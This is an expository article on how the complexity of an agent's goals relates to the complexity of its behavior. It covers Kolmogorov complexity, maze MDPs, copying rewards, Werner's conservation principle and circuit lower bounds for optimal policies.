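# How the complexity of an agent's goals relates to the complexity of its behavior

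## What does it mean for a goal or a behavior to be complex?

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People usually describe agents by their goals, because a goal is usually much shorter to state than the behavior it produces. "Win at chess" takes three words, while a list of the right move in every chess position would be too long to write down. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, ask how complex behavior can get when the goal is simple, whether complex behavior implies a complex goal, and whether an observer who sees only the behavior can tell if the goal is simple or complex. The answers depend heavily on what "complex" means, and researchers use the word for several quantities, one of which can be high while another is low.

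### A maze with one reward

Suppose a robot is in a square maze of 10,000 cells (100 by 100) with a single exit. In each cell it can try to move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The standard way to model this is as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) lists the usual components of an MDP: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for where each action leads, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the maze, the states are the cells, the actions are the four moves, and the walls determine the transitions. The states, actions and transitions together make up the robot's environment.

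The reward function, the usual formal stand-in for a goal, scores each state, or each state and action. Here it gives 1 for reaching the exit, where the run ends, and 0 for everything else. Because of the discount, the robot does best by getting out as fast as it can. A utility function is more general because it scores whole histories or outcomes. It can express a goal such as "walk every corridor once before leaving", which no fixed score per cell can capture because it depends on the entire route.

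A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, including situations that never arise. In the maze, the policy amounts to an arrow in each of the 10,000 cells. (Policies can also be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.) A planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A rational planner finds the shortest route from every cell, while an irrational one might produce a policy of turning left at every junction, whatever the rewards are. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions. If the robot starts in a far corner and gets out after 240 moves, the trajectory shows at most 240 of the 10,000 arrows.

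### Description length

The most common measure of complexity in this field is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the conditional form as

K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x },

where U is a universal computer, one that can simulate any other, |p| is the length of the program p, and y is extra information that the program gets free of charge. With y empty this is plain K(x). A string of a million zeros has a very small K, since a short loop prints it. At the other extreme, a program can always contain the string and print it literally, so K never exceeds the length of the string by much.

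The definition refers to a particular computer, or equivalently a particular programming language, but this choice changes K by at most a constant. A machine for language A can run programs written in language B if an interpreter for B is put in front of them. The interpreter has a fixed length, so an object's complexity in A is at most its complexity in B plus that length. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Andrey Kolmogorov on the size of this effect. He expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which leaves the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes.

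Goals are often much shorter than *War and Peace*, though, and for short strings the constant is a real problem. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that it can be arbitrarily large and can swamp the complexity of a short string. It can even reverse a ranking. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the construction: if one string is simpler than another, design a new language that is identical to the old one except that some very short program now triggers the long program for the more complex string. So a claim that one goal costs 50 bits and another 80 means little until someone fixes the language. A gap of thousands of bits is much safer, at least among languages that nobody rigged for the purpose. (No program can compute K exactly in any of these languages, so every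 practical figure is an estimate or an upper bound.)

### The maze in bits

Picking one of four actions takes 2 bits, so a lookup table for a maze of 10,000 cells takes 20,000 bits. For nearly all such tables, no program that produces the table is much shorter. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so, as Bédard shows, fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can have a program that saves more than c bits. With c = 10, fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. The same count holds when the program is given information that doesn't count toward its length, so a map of the maze does not help with a typical table.

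The table of a robot that heads for the exit is one of the rare exceptions. If the program receives the maze as data, with the exit marked, the reward function is one line of code, "1 if this cell is the exit, otherwise 0", which takes perhaps 200 bits. The planner can be a breadth-first search. It labels the exit 0, every cell one step away 1, and the unlabelled neighbors of those cells 2, continuing until every cell has a number. It then points each arrow at a neighboring cell with a lower number. In an ordinary programming language, the planner takes a few hundred characters, or roughly 3,000 bits. The goal and planner together reproduce all 10,000 arrows using about a sixth as many bits as the table. For a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the same program still works, while the table grows to 2 million bits.

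This comparison depends on the maze being given. In a maze without loops, every cell other than the exit has exactly one passage that leads toward the exit, and its arrow points down that passage. Anyone who has the arrows can therefore redraw the whole maze. Without the map, describing the policy takes about as many bits as describing the maze itself, which is more than 16,000 for a typical loop-free maze of this size. Those bits describe the walls rather than the robot's goal, so the conditional quantity K(policy | environment) is usually the relevant one.

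Now take away the exit reward and scatter rewards over the cells with no pattern, each cell getting 0, 1, 2 or 3. The reward function has become a list of 10,000 entries at 2 bits each. By the same counting argument, almost no such list has a description much shorter than 20,000 bits, even with the map supplied. The goal now costs as much as the lookup table, and describing the robot as "a maximizer of these rewards" saves nothing, since the planner comes on top. With 256 possible reward values per cell the goal would cost 80,000 bits, four times the price of just listing the actions. (The behavior that such a reward produces may still turn out simple. The count shows only that the goal offers no shortcut to describing it.)

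### What "complex behavior" can refer to

So far, "complexity of behavior" has meant K(π|M), the length of the shortest program for the policy π given the environment M. The phrase has at least three other meanings.

One is the computation needed to run the policy. K ignores running time, so a program that needs a billion years counts the same as one that needs a millisecond. This hardly matters in the maze, because breadth-first search deals with each cell once. The rules of chess fit on a page, and working backward from finished games yields perfect play in principle. But as Hernández-Orallo (2013) observes in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, someone who knows the rules still faces a far from trivial computation, even though unlimited time would settle it. K also ignores the effort that goes into making a policy. A short program that trains a chess network through self-play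 with a fixed random seed, then runs the result, counts as a complete description of that network, even if the network has billions of parameters.

Circuit complexity measures the computation that K leaves out. It is the size (number of gates) or depth (longest chain of gates) of the smallest logic circuit that computes a function, in this case the function from situations to actions. Leonid Levin's measure Kt combines program length and computation by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The length of a program doesn't determine how much computation it needs. Perfect chess has a short program but, as far as anyone knows, no fast one, while the patternless arrow table takes 20,000 bits to write down but only a single lookup per move to run.

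"Complex behavior" can also mean a complex trajectory. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the execution complexity of a policy π from a start state s₀ as

C(s₀, π) = K(a₀, a₁, …, a_T),

the Kolmogorov complexity of the one sequence of actions that the policy produces from there. They tested it on a robot that crosses an open square room from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward only at the far corner. A great many routes are equally short in such a room, and a search for the simplest of them found two main types: long runs of the same action, such as all the way right and then all the way down, and regular alternation between right and down. The lowest estimated complexities were 47.30 in a room 10 cells wide, 36.49 in one of 20 cells and 58.80 in one of 60. It is odd that a route of 38 moves should come out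 simpler than a route of 18, and the estimation method may be to blame; Stefansson and Johansson raise that possibility for other irregularities in their results.

A trajectory can be far more complex than the policy behind it. Hernández-Orallo imagines an environment that emits an incompressible stream of observations and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The actions are then as incompressible as the stream, yet the policy is just "copy the input". A trajectory can also be far simpler than the policy. If the maze robot starts three cells from the exit in a straight corridor, its whole trajectory is "right, right, right". A 3,000-bit breadth-first planner produces that sequence, and so does a 20,000-bit patternless table that happens to have the correct arrow in those three cells, so the trajectory alone can't show which policy produced it.

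The remaining quantity is the policy information cost, which measures how far an agent's actions depend on its situation. Wu and Sims, who use it as a penalty for learning agents in small grid worlds, write it as the mutual information between actions and states:

I(A; S) = E[ log π(a|s) − log p(a) ].

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, and the average runs over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there. For a single state, the expected value of the bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities in that state differ from p(a). Some researchers measure the divergence from a fixed default policy instead. The average is then at least as large as the mutual information, and equals it only when the default policy matches p(a). With base-2 logarithms, the mutual information is in bits per decision, and it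 can be at most 2 bits for an agent with four actions.

Information cost and program length can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one robot, on a grid of 10,000 cells, moves right everywhere except in 100 cells scattered without pattern, where it makes one of the other three moves. Each "right" contributes only about 0.014 bits because the robot nearly always moves right, and each exception contributes about 8.2 bits, so the information cost averages about 0.1 bits per decision. But a program for this policy needs about 960 bits to record the location and direction of every exception. A second robot picks its move by adding its row and column numbers and taking the remainder after division by 4. Its action changes at every step, so its information cost is the full 2 bits per decision, but its program is one short expression. These figures are rough and weight all cells equally, although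 an actual robot would visit some cells more often than others.

| Policy in the maze | Shortest program, given the map | Information cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | under 100 bits | 0 bits |
| Row plus column, remainder after division by 4 | under 100 bits | 2 bits |
| Right, except in 100 scattered cells | about 960 bits | about 0.1 bits |
| Shortest way to the exit | at most about 3,000 bits | up to 2 bits |
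| Patternless table | about 20,000 bits | about 2 bits |

Information cost measures how much the action varies with the situation, but not whether that variation follows a rule. Measuring it over longer stretches of behavior partly fixes this. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) uses the mutual information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of actions. It predicts what comes next from what the agent has already encoded, so only the unpredicted part adds bits. A robot halfway down a long corridor therefore needs almost no new bits for the next cell, whereas it would need bits again at every step if each decision were measured separately.

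### Complex goals and difficult goals

The matching measure for goals is the number of bits needed to specify the reward or utility function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes goal complexity this way when it compares formal measures of agency. People ordinarily conflate this with how hard the goal is to achieve. One proposal for AI governance combines both meanings in a single scale.

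Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest rating AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity, so that regulators can fit oversight to the kind of agent. The goal-complexity scale has six levels. A GC.0 agent has no goal. A GC.1 agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and a GC.2 agent does so through a more complex sequence of actions. A GC.3 agent must break a goal into subgoals, and a GC.4 agent must balance and order many subgoals that may themselves be difficult. A GC.5 agent can also generate its own goals without limit and make sense of underspecified ones.

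Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer four ways to make the scale measurable: Kolmogorov complexity, the entropy of the possible goal states, the length of the plan and the computing resources that success requires. They link GC.1 to P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. They link GC.3 and GC.4 to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time but may take longer to find, and GC.5 to problems that no algorithm can decide. Their guiding image is a maze, which becomes more complex as the number of steps to the destination, the choices at each junction and the overall size increase.

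These yardsticks measure different things, so they can disagree about which of two goals is more complex. Enlarging the running example's maze from 100 to 1,000 cells a side makes "reach the exit" a more complex goal by the guiding image but leaves its description length unchanged. Scattering patternless rewards over the small maze raises the description length from a couple of hundred bits to 20,000, yet standard algorithms still find the best policy in polynomial time, so the goal stays at GC.1 by the computational yardstick. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel equate GC.0, the bottom of the scale, with minimal algorithmic information, reasoning that there is no compressible pattern of purposeful behavior to encode. That is reasonable for the goal, since an absent goal needs no description, but it is backwards for behavior, because a string without compressible patterns has maximal K.

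The levels describe what an agent is able to pursue, so the scale is probably best read as a rating of planning ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that oversight gets harder as agents take on objectives that people cannot easily evaluate, so a regulator may well need such a rating. But the scale is poorly suited to questions about how goals relate to behavior. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, at GC.2 because it has one unified goal, to maximize its chance of winning. They rate the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 higher, at GC.3, because it handles a range of complicated requests. Yet Go, generalized to boards of any size, is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so the computational yardstick would place AlphaGo no lower than the chatbot. Description length alone would justify AlphaGo's low grade, but then the grade would not reflect how hard its moves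 are to compute.

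## How complex can behavior be when the goal is simple?

An agent with a simple goal can behave in complicated ways. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It angles up a steep ridge of sand, detours around a pebble and stops to meet another ant, leaving an irregular path that is hard to describe. But the ant knows only roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon hypothesized that the ant is simple, and that the apparent complexity of its behavior is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment" around it. Another small creature with a home in the same place might leave much the same path, as might an ant-sized machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle.

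Simon calls this an empirical hypothesis and judges it by whether a few simple properties can account for what the ant does. He then extends it to people, but only to their thinking, and counts a person's memory as part of the environment. Treating memory this way weakens the claim considerably, because nothing a person has learned then adds to the person's own complexity.

Part of the hypothesis can be established without experiments, though. A short proof shows that if an agent pursues its goal optimally, there is a limit to how much more complex its behavior can be than its goal.

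### From the goal to the policy

Let M be a finite MDP whose probabilities and rewards are all fractions, so that a computer can handle them exactly. We can write a planner that takes M and a reward function R, computes the best total reward available from each state, and outputs the action that leads to it. If several actions tie, the planner picks whichever comes first in a fixed list. We call the resulting policy π.

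Someone who already has M needs only two things to reproduce π: the planner, and the shortest program that produces R from M. If the planner is c₁ bits long, then

K(π|M) ≤ K(R|M) + c₁.

The same planner works for every goal and every environment of this kind, so c₁ never changes. In the maze, the exit reward took about 200 bits and the breadth-first search about 3,000, so the policy needs at most about 3,200 bits however large the maze is. Here c₁ is fifteen times the size of the goal, so a result stated "up to a constant" can leave out most of the total when the problem is small.

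Hernández-Orallo proves a version in which the description of the environment includes the reward. His proof uses a program that simulates every possible sequence of actions up to time t and keeps those with the highest reward. The complexity of the simplest optimal sequence is therefore at most the complexity of the environment plus K(t) plus a constant, where K(t) is the number of bits needed to specify t, about 20 for a million steps. The same bound holds for the simplest optimal policy. *Jelly Bean World* (2020), which presents a simulated world for testing agents that never stop learning, contains a similar proof for agents with no final step. In that proof, the planner looks far enough ahead that any later rewards would not affect its choice.

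### From the policy back to the goal

The inequality also has a converse. Take any deterministic policy π, however strange, and reward the agent for doing what π does:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that departs from π gets 0 for that step and at most 9 from all later steps, so π is the only optimal policy. A program for R_π can consist of a program for π plus a line that compares the agent's action with π(s). If that line takes c₂ bits, then K(R_π|M) ≤ K(π|M) + c₂.

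Now let G(π|M) be the complexity of the simplest reward function for which the planner outputs π. The copying reward is one candidate, so G can't be much larger than K(π|M). The first inequality applies to every candidate, including the simplest, so G can't be much smaller either:

K(π|M) − c₁ ≤ G(π|M) ≤ K(π|M) + c₂.

Under the two-sided bound, the simplest goal for which a policy is optimal is as complex as the policy itself, given the environment, up to a constant. If a general planner takes about 3,000 bits, no goal shorter than about 17,000 bits can produce the patternless 20,000-bit table. Simple goals can produce very few of the possible behaviors. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so goals of that size can produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies for the maze.

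*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI agents on rewards learned from people, uses a version of the copying reward to argue that a suitable reward function always exists. If an agent gets a reward every few steps, but only while its behavior so far is what its users want, then an optimal agent will keep behaving as they want. The paper adds that a reward model may be unable to represent or learn such a function.

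Scoring whole histories also fixes a flaw in R_π, which can fail when a run has an end. Suppose π sends the maze robot to the exit and the robot is one step away. Obeying π earns 1 and ends the run. If the robot instead alternates forever between stepping back and obeying π, it earns 1 on every second move, for a total of about 4.7. Scoring whole histories can prevent this by giving the robot nothing more after its first departure from π. Another fix is to give 0 for obeying and −1 for disobeying, since the robot then gains nothing by staying in the maze.

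The copying reward shows that if any reward is allowed, even a robot that twitches in a fixed arbitrary pattern maximizes some reward. Some researchers conclude that we learn nothing about an agent by calling it a reward maximizer, and under that condition they are right. But the copying reward is no shorter than the behavior it explains, so it doesn't compress that behavior. For this reason, Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence penalizes complex goals.

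### What the proof needs

The planner exists only if a program can compute the optimal policy. Dynamic programming does this quickly for finite MDPs. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) puts the running time at the order of N⁴ operations when the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most N. Planning is much harder when the agent can't see the full state, as when a maze robot sees only the walls next to it. Such an environment is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. No algorithm computes optimal policies for all POMDPs, according to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023). If the goal is the highest average reward over an unlimited time, no algorithm can even approximate them in every case, as *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011)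 shows. Without such an algorithm, the proof has no planner and so no constant c₁.

Leike and Hutter (2015) study an even more extreme case in *On the Computability of AIXI*. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every environment in a vast class, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition is short, but no program can compute its policy, so K(π) is infinite.

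The upper bound can often be applied to a nearly optimal policy. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent knows its environment and the environment is computable, a program can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best. The upper bound then holds for that policy if we add the length of a description of the margin. Exact optimality is harder because of ties. To compare two actions, a program can keep looking further ahead until the remaining rewards are too small to reverse the ranking. If the two actions are exactly equal in value, it may look ahead forever, even though either action would do.

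Without a rule for breaking ties, the first inequality can fail even when the planner can detect them. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the patternless 20,000-bit table, although the goal takes only a few bits. With the rule "take the first action in the list", the planner outputs "always up" and the inequality holds again. More ordinary goals have the same problem. In an open room of 100 by 100 cells with the exit in the bottom right corner, moving right and moving down are equally good in 99 × 99 = 9,801 cells. A robot that chose between them without any pattern would have a policy of nearly 10,000 bits but would still always take a shortest route.

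The copying reward avoids ties because it scores actions. A reward that scores only cells can't always avoid them. In a dead end, for example, three of the four moves hit a wall and leave the robot in place, so such a reward can't make one of the three better than the others. The copying reward also works only for deterministic policies. A policy that flips a coin between two actions can be optimal only if they tie, so it is never the only optimal policy.

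The proof also assumes that the planner is known. If the planner could be anything, rational or not, the complexity of the behavior puts no upper or lower limit on the complexity of the goal. One possible planner ignores the reward and outputs a stored table of 20,000 bits, so its behavior is as complex as the table however simple the goal is. Another always goes left whatever the goal, so its behavior stays simple even if the goal is complex.

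### Where the extra complexity comes from

When the assumptions hold, an optimal policy can be much more complex than its goal only if the extra complexity comes from outside the goal. For Simon's ant and for a robot in a loop-free maze, it comes from the environment. The arrows that make up the robot's policy mostly describe the maze's walls.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They imagine an observer who knows that the environment has n states and m actions, and who treats all possible transition probabilities between states as equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a given reward gives this observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

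The proof starts with any two policies and any environment in which one of them is optimal. Swapping the effects of their two actions in each state where they differ makes the other policy optimal. All mⁿ policies are therefore optimal in equally large shares of the possible environments. Environments where policies tie exactly make up a share of size zero, so learning which policy is optimal cuts the range of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

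For 10,000 states and four actions, this comes to 20,000 bits, the most a policy of that size can hold. The figure is the same for every non-constant reward that depends only on the state, whether it singles out one target state or gives all the states values with no pattern. Once the goal is fixed, the optimal policy varies only with the environment.

This is about as close as anyone has come to turning Simon's hypothesis into a theorem, but the environments that Harwood and colleagues average over are much messier than a beach. In a typical one, every action can lead from any state to any other, with probabilities that follow no pattern. In an open room, by contrast, each move leads to a neighboring cell, and an optimal policy can be as simple as "go right, then down", which reveals very little.

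*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) analyzes controllers such as thermostats, whose goal is just to keep some reading steady. It measures a controller's success by how much simpler the reading is with control than without it. The greater the success, the more the mathematics favors controllers that share a lot of information with the system they control. A very simple goal can therefore require a controller that contains a lot of information about a complicated system.

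Chance in the environment can also make an agent's trajectory complex without making its policy more complex. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps, a gust of wind pushes a robot left or right with equal probability, and the robot steps back against it. The robot's sequence of actions is as random as 1,000 fair coin flips, so its complexity is almost certainly close to 1,000 bits. The policy, "step against the wind", is still one line.

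Computation can make behavior look very rich while adding almost nothing to its Kolmogorov complexity. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are simple to describe, and deterministic processing can't meaningfully raise Kolmogorov complexity, so by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues reject that conclusion and propose another measure, epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

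Limited computing power also affects what looks random. Cryptographers believe that some short programs turn a short random seed into a long output that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. If a robot took its 10,000 arrows from such a program, its policy would be simple but would look like the patternless table to any realistic observer.

Hernández-Orallo notes that the bound can fail if the measure of complexity includes running time, as Levin's Kt does. His proof relies on simulating every sequence of actions, and with four actions and 240 steps there are 4²⁴⁰ sequences. Simulating them adds about 480 bits to Kt, which is as many as it takes to write down the 240 best actions, so the short description loses its advantage. A short description that uses breadth-first search keeps its advantage in the maze because the search visits each cell only once.

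### One chess agent, three sizes

Researchers who study goal-directedness have debated a chess example that uses round numbers. A test for checkmate takes 100 bytes of machine code. A training program of 50,000 bytes uses self-play to produce a neural network that plays chess well, and the network takes up a billion bytes. The example leaves open which of these three sizes should count as the agent's complexity.

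K is 100 bytes for the goal and at most about 50,000 bytes for the policy, since K ignores the time spent on training. This assumes a fixed random seed. If the training used truly random bits, the description would have to include them, because without them it would produce a different network of the same general kind. The agent runs the full billion-byte network when it picks a move. That size matters to anyone who wants to play against it, because nobody can repeat the training before each move. A much smaller network might play equally well, although some simple goals may require policies that no small circuit can compute.

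If only program length matters, even 50,000 bytes is more than chess requires. Leike and Hutter point out that searching the whole game tree would solve the game, given unlimited computing power. The code for this search is short and works unchanged on a larger board. Simon would also consider the agent simple, because the network's billion bytes are learned and he would count them as part of the environment.

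Unlike the full search, the trained network makes mistakes. Its policy is not optimal for the 100-byte goal of checkmate, so the two-sided bound applies instead to the simplest reward for which all of the network's moves, including its blunders, are optimal. This reward is as complex as the policy, up to a constant, so it could be far longer than 100 bytes. An observer who assumed that the network was perfectly rational would infer an elaborate goal that encoded all of its errors.

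### Werner's conservation principle

Simon's ant suggests that simple agents can do complicated things. In the 1990s Eric Werner, who studied systems of many agents, argued for a limit he called the principle of conservation of complexity, which is that agents can achieve complex goals only if they or their environment are complex enough to match. He used it to examine claims about reactive robots, which respond directly to what they sense. Harwood and colleagues recall that Rodney Brooks, the best-known advocate of these robots, held that "the world is its own best model".

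Werner (2011), in *On Programs and Genomes*, applies the principle to embryos. The complexity of an organism's development, he writes, is less than the combined complexity of the genome, the cell machinery that interprets it and the environment. The corresponding statement for agents is easy to prove when nothing is left to chance. A program that contains the agent and the environment can simulate them together and print the outcome, so

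K(outcome) ≤ K(agent) + K(environment) + c,

apart from a few bits to say when to stop. "Conservation" is a misleading name for this, because complexity can also disappear. A complex agent in a complex building may produce nothing but an empty room.

Suppose an agent must lay a million black and white tiles in one particular patternless order. Describing the order takes about a million bits, so that information must already be in the agent's memory or somewhere in the environment, perhaps painted on the floor. The two-sided bound gives the same result. If the floor is blank, the goal and the policy each take about a million bits to describe. If the order is painted on the floor, both can be described briefly as "copy the floor".

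But we can learn little from the principle about goals that are merely difficult, such as playing perfect chess, which takes a lot of time but only a short program. The principle is also false if "complex goal" means a complex reward function. For example, an empty corridor might have 1,000 cells, numbered from left to right, and the reward for being in a cell might be ten times its number plus a patternless digit from 0 to 3. This goal takes about 2,000 bits to describe, but the corridor is simple, and a simple agent that always goes right achieves the goal perfectly.

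## Can a simple goal demand behavior that no small circuit can produce?

The two-sided bound limits how long the description of an optimal policy can be. But an agent also has to run its policy on limited hardware, before the situation changes. Complexity theorists study these limits with Boolean circuits, which pass n input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates to produce output bits. If a circuit computes a policy, its size in gates corresponds roughly to how much hardware the agent needs, and its depth to how long the agent takes to react.

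Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each n, and ask how fast the size grows. The size is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. For a situation of 100 bits, n³ is a million gates, which fits on a cheap chip. A lookup table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, which nobody could build. (Naming a cell in the 100-by-100 maze takes only 14 bits, so there even the patternless table is small enough.)

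Polynomial size is a loose limit. A program that finishes in t steps corresponds to a circuit of at most about t² gates, so the limit allows every program with a polynomial running time, as well as every neural network of polynomial size. It applies only to the size of the finished circuit, however hard that circuit is to find. If no circuit of polynomial size computes a policy, no amount of training can produce a network of polynomial size that does.

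Constant depth is a much stricter limit. The number of levels must stay the same as n grows, although each gate may take any number of inputs. Such a circuit takes the same time to respond however large its input is.

### A game against a player with unlimited power

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) describes environments with simple rules and a one-bit reward in which, under a standard assumption, no circuit of polynomial size acts even approximately optimally. The construction starts from a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin, who both see the same yes-or-no question, such as whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points match. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer is yes. Arthur can do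 only a polynomial amount of computation and doesn't trust Merlin, so he flips coins to choose his challenges. He might pick a link at random and ask for the colors of its two ends, which must differ from each other and agree with Merlin's earlier replies. After a polynomial number of steps, Arthur accepts or rejects.

If the answer is yes, the game must give Merlin a strategy that always convinces Arthur. If the answer is no, Arthur must almost certainly reject, whatever Merlin does.

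Coloring doesn't need such a game, because Merlin could hand over a finished coloring. But theorists proved around 1990 that a game of this kind exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

Allender and colleagues turn the game into an MDP by making Merlin the agent and Arthur the environment. The state is a complete snapshot of Arthur's computation, written in bits, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. On Merlin's turn, the action is the bit he sends. When Arthur flips a coin or computes, the action has no effect. Each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the current one, because a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, changes its memory in only one place at a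 time. One bit of the state records whether Arthur has accepted, and that bit is the reward. The agent's expected reward is therefore the probability that it convinces Arthur.

The theorem assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuit families can solve. Under this assumption, there is a family of these MDPs such that, for any polynomial limit on circuit size and any polynomial factor, there are infinitely many n at which no circuit within the limit comes within that factor of the best expected reward. With a limit of n¹⁰ gates, for example, there are infinitely many n at which no circuit achieves even 1/n³ of the best expected reward.

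The proof supposes that a small circuit always earns at least, say, 1% of the optimum, and uses it to replace Merlin. If the answer to Arthur's question is yes, the optimum is 1, so the circuit convinces Arthur in at least 1% of games. Over 500 games, the chance that it never succeeds is below 1%. If the answer is no, Arthur will almost certainly reject all 500 times. Playing 500 games and checking whether Arthur ever accepts therefore answers the question. A circuit of polynomial size can do all of this, including Arthur's part. It doesn't need random coin flips, because for each n some fixed set of flips works for every input, and a designer could build those into the hardware. Such a circuit would contradict the assumption that no small circuit can solve the problem.

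Researchers already knew that computing an optimal policy from the description of such an MDP is intractable. This left open whether a compact policy always exists but is hard to find, like a three-coloring, which is short to write down. Allender and colleagues show that, under their assumption, a compact policy does not always exist. They also note that the problem can be chosen so that small circuits do very badly on a substantial share of inputs.

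The theorem concerns how circuit size grows with n, so it doesn't identify any particular n at which a million gates are too few. The environments are also artificial. Still, an agent of polynomial size that pursues this one-bit goal must fall far short of the goal in infinitely many of these environments.

### The status of the assumption

As of late November 2026, there was no published proof that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, though most complexity theorists believe it. If PSPACE were contained in P/poly, a small circuit could always take Merlin's place, and his unlimited power would be unnecessary. A result by Ryan Williams also suggests that memory is more powerful than time. According to the roundup *year in review 2025*, he showed that any computation of t steps can run in little more than √t memory, since a computer can reuse memory but not time.

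Known circuit lower bounds apply to much larger classes. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, proved that some problems need circuits of nearly the largest possible size, but those problems come from a class that allows exponential time and extra help from Merlin-Arthur queries. Atserias and Müller (2026), in *From Gödel incompleteness to the consistency of circuit lower bounds*, showed that a weak system of arithmetic can't prove that polynomial-size circuits solve every exponential-time problem. The corresponding result for PSPACE depends on a step they could not establish.

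The largest recent advance concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. Researchers had since the late 1970s regarded such a proof as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs don't settle the question for Boolean circuits, which can manipulate individual bits.

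A proof that some NP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size would be enough for Allender and colleagues' theorem, since PSPACE contains NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would only rule out a single fast program for all input sizes. The theorem requires ruling out small circuits that may be completely different for each size.

### A hard value function with an easy policy

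For constant-depth circuits, theorists can prove limits without such an assumption. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) uses one of these limits to compare an environment's rules with its value function. The value function gives the total reward an optimal agent can still collect from each state.

Their simplest example is the parity MDP. With four bits, the state is a string such as 0110, and at each step the agent chooses two positions and flips the bits there. Choosing the same position twice leaves the state unchanged. A run lasts four steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins at 0000.

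The reward needs only a shallow circuit, which checks that all four bits are 0:

r(s) = (NOT s₁) AND (NOT s₂) AND (NOT s₃) AND (NOT s₄).

(The formula printed in the paper omits the NOTs and would reward 1111 instead, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The dynamics are just as easy to compute, because a circuit can find a bit's new value using only its old value and whether the action names its position once.

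The value function is harder because flipping two bits changes the number of ones by 2, by −2 or not at all. If the agent starts with an odd number of ones, the number therefore stays odd and the agent can never reach 0000.

| Number of ones | Example | States of this kind | Best total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0100 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0110 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1011 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 | 2 |

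The value is positive exactly when the number of ones is even, so a circuit for the value function would also compute parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd). The simplest kind of two-level circuit lists every even pattern, which takes 8 patterns for four bits and 2⁹⁹ for a hundred. Extra levels help, but theorists proved in the 1980s that no circuit with a fixed number of levels and polynomial size can compute parity.

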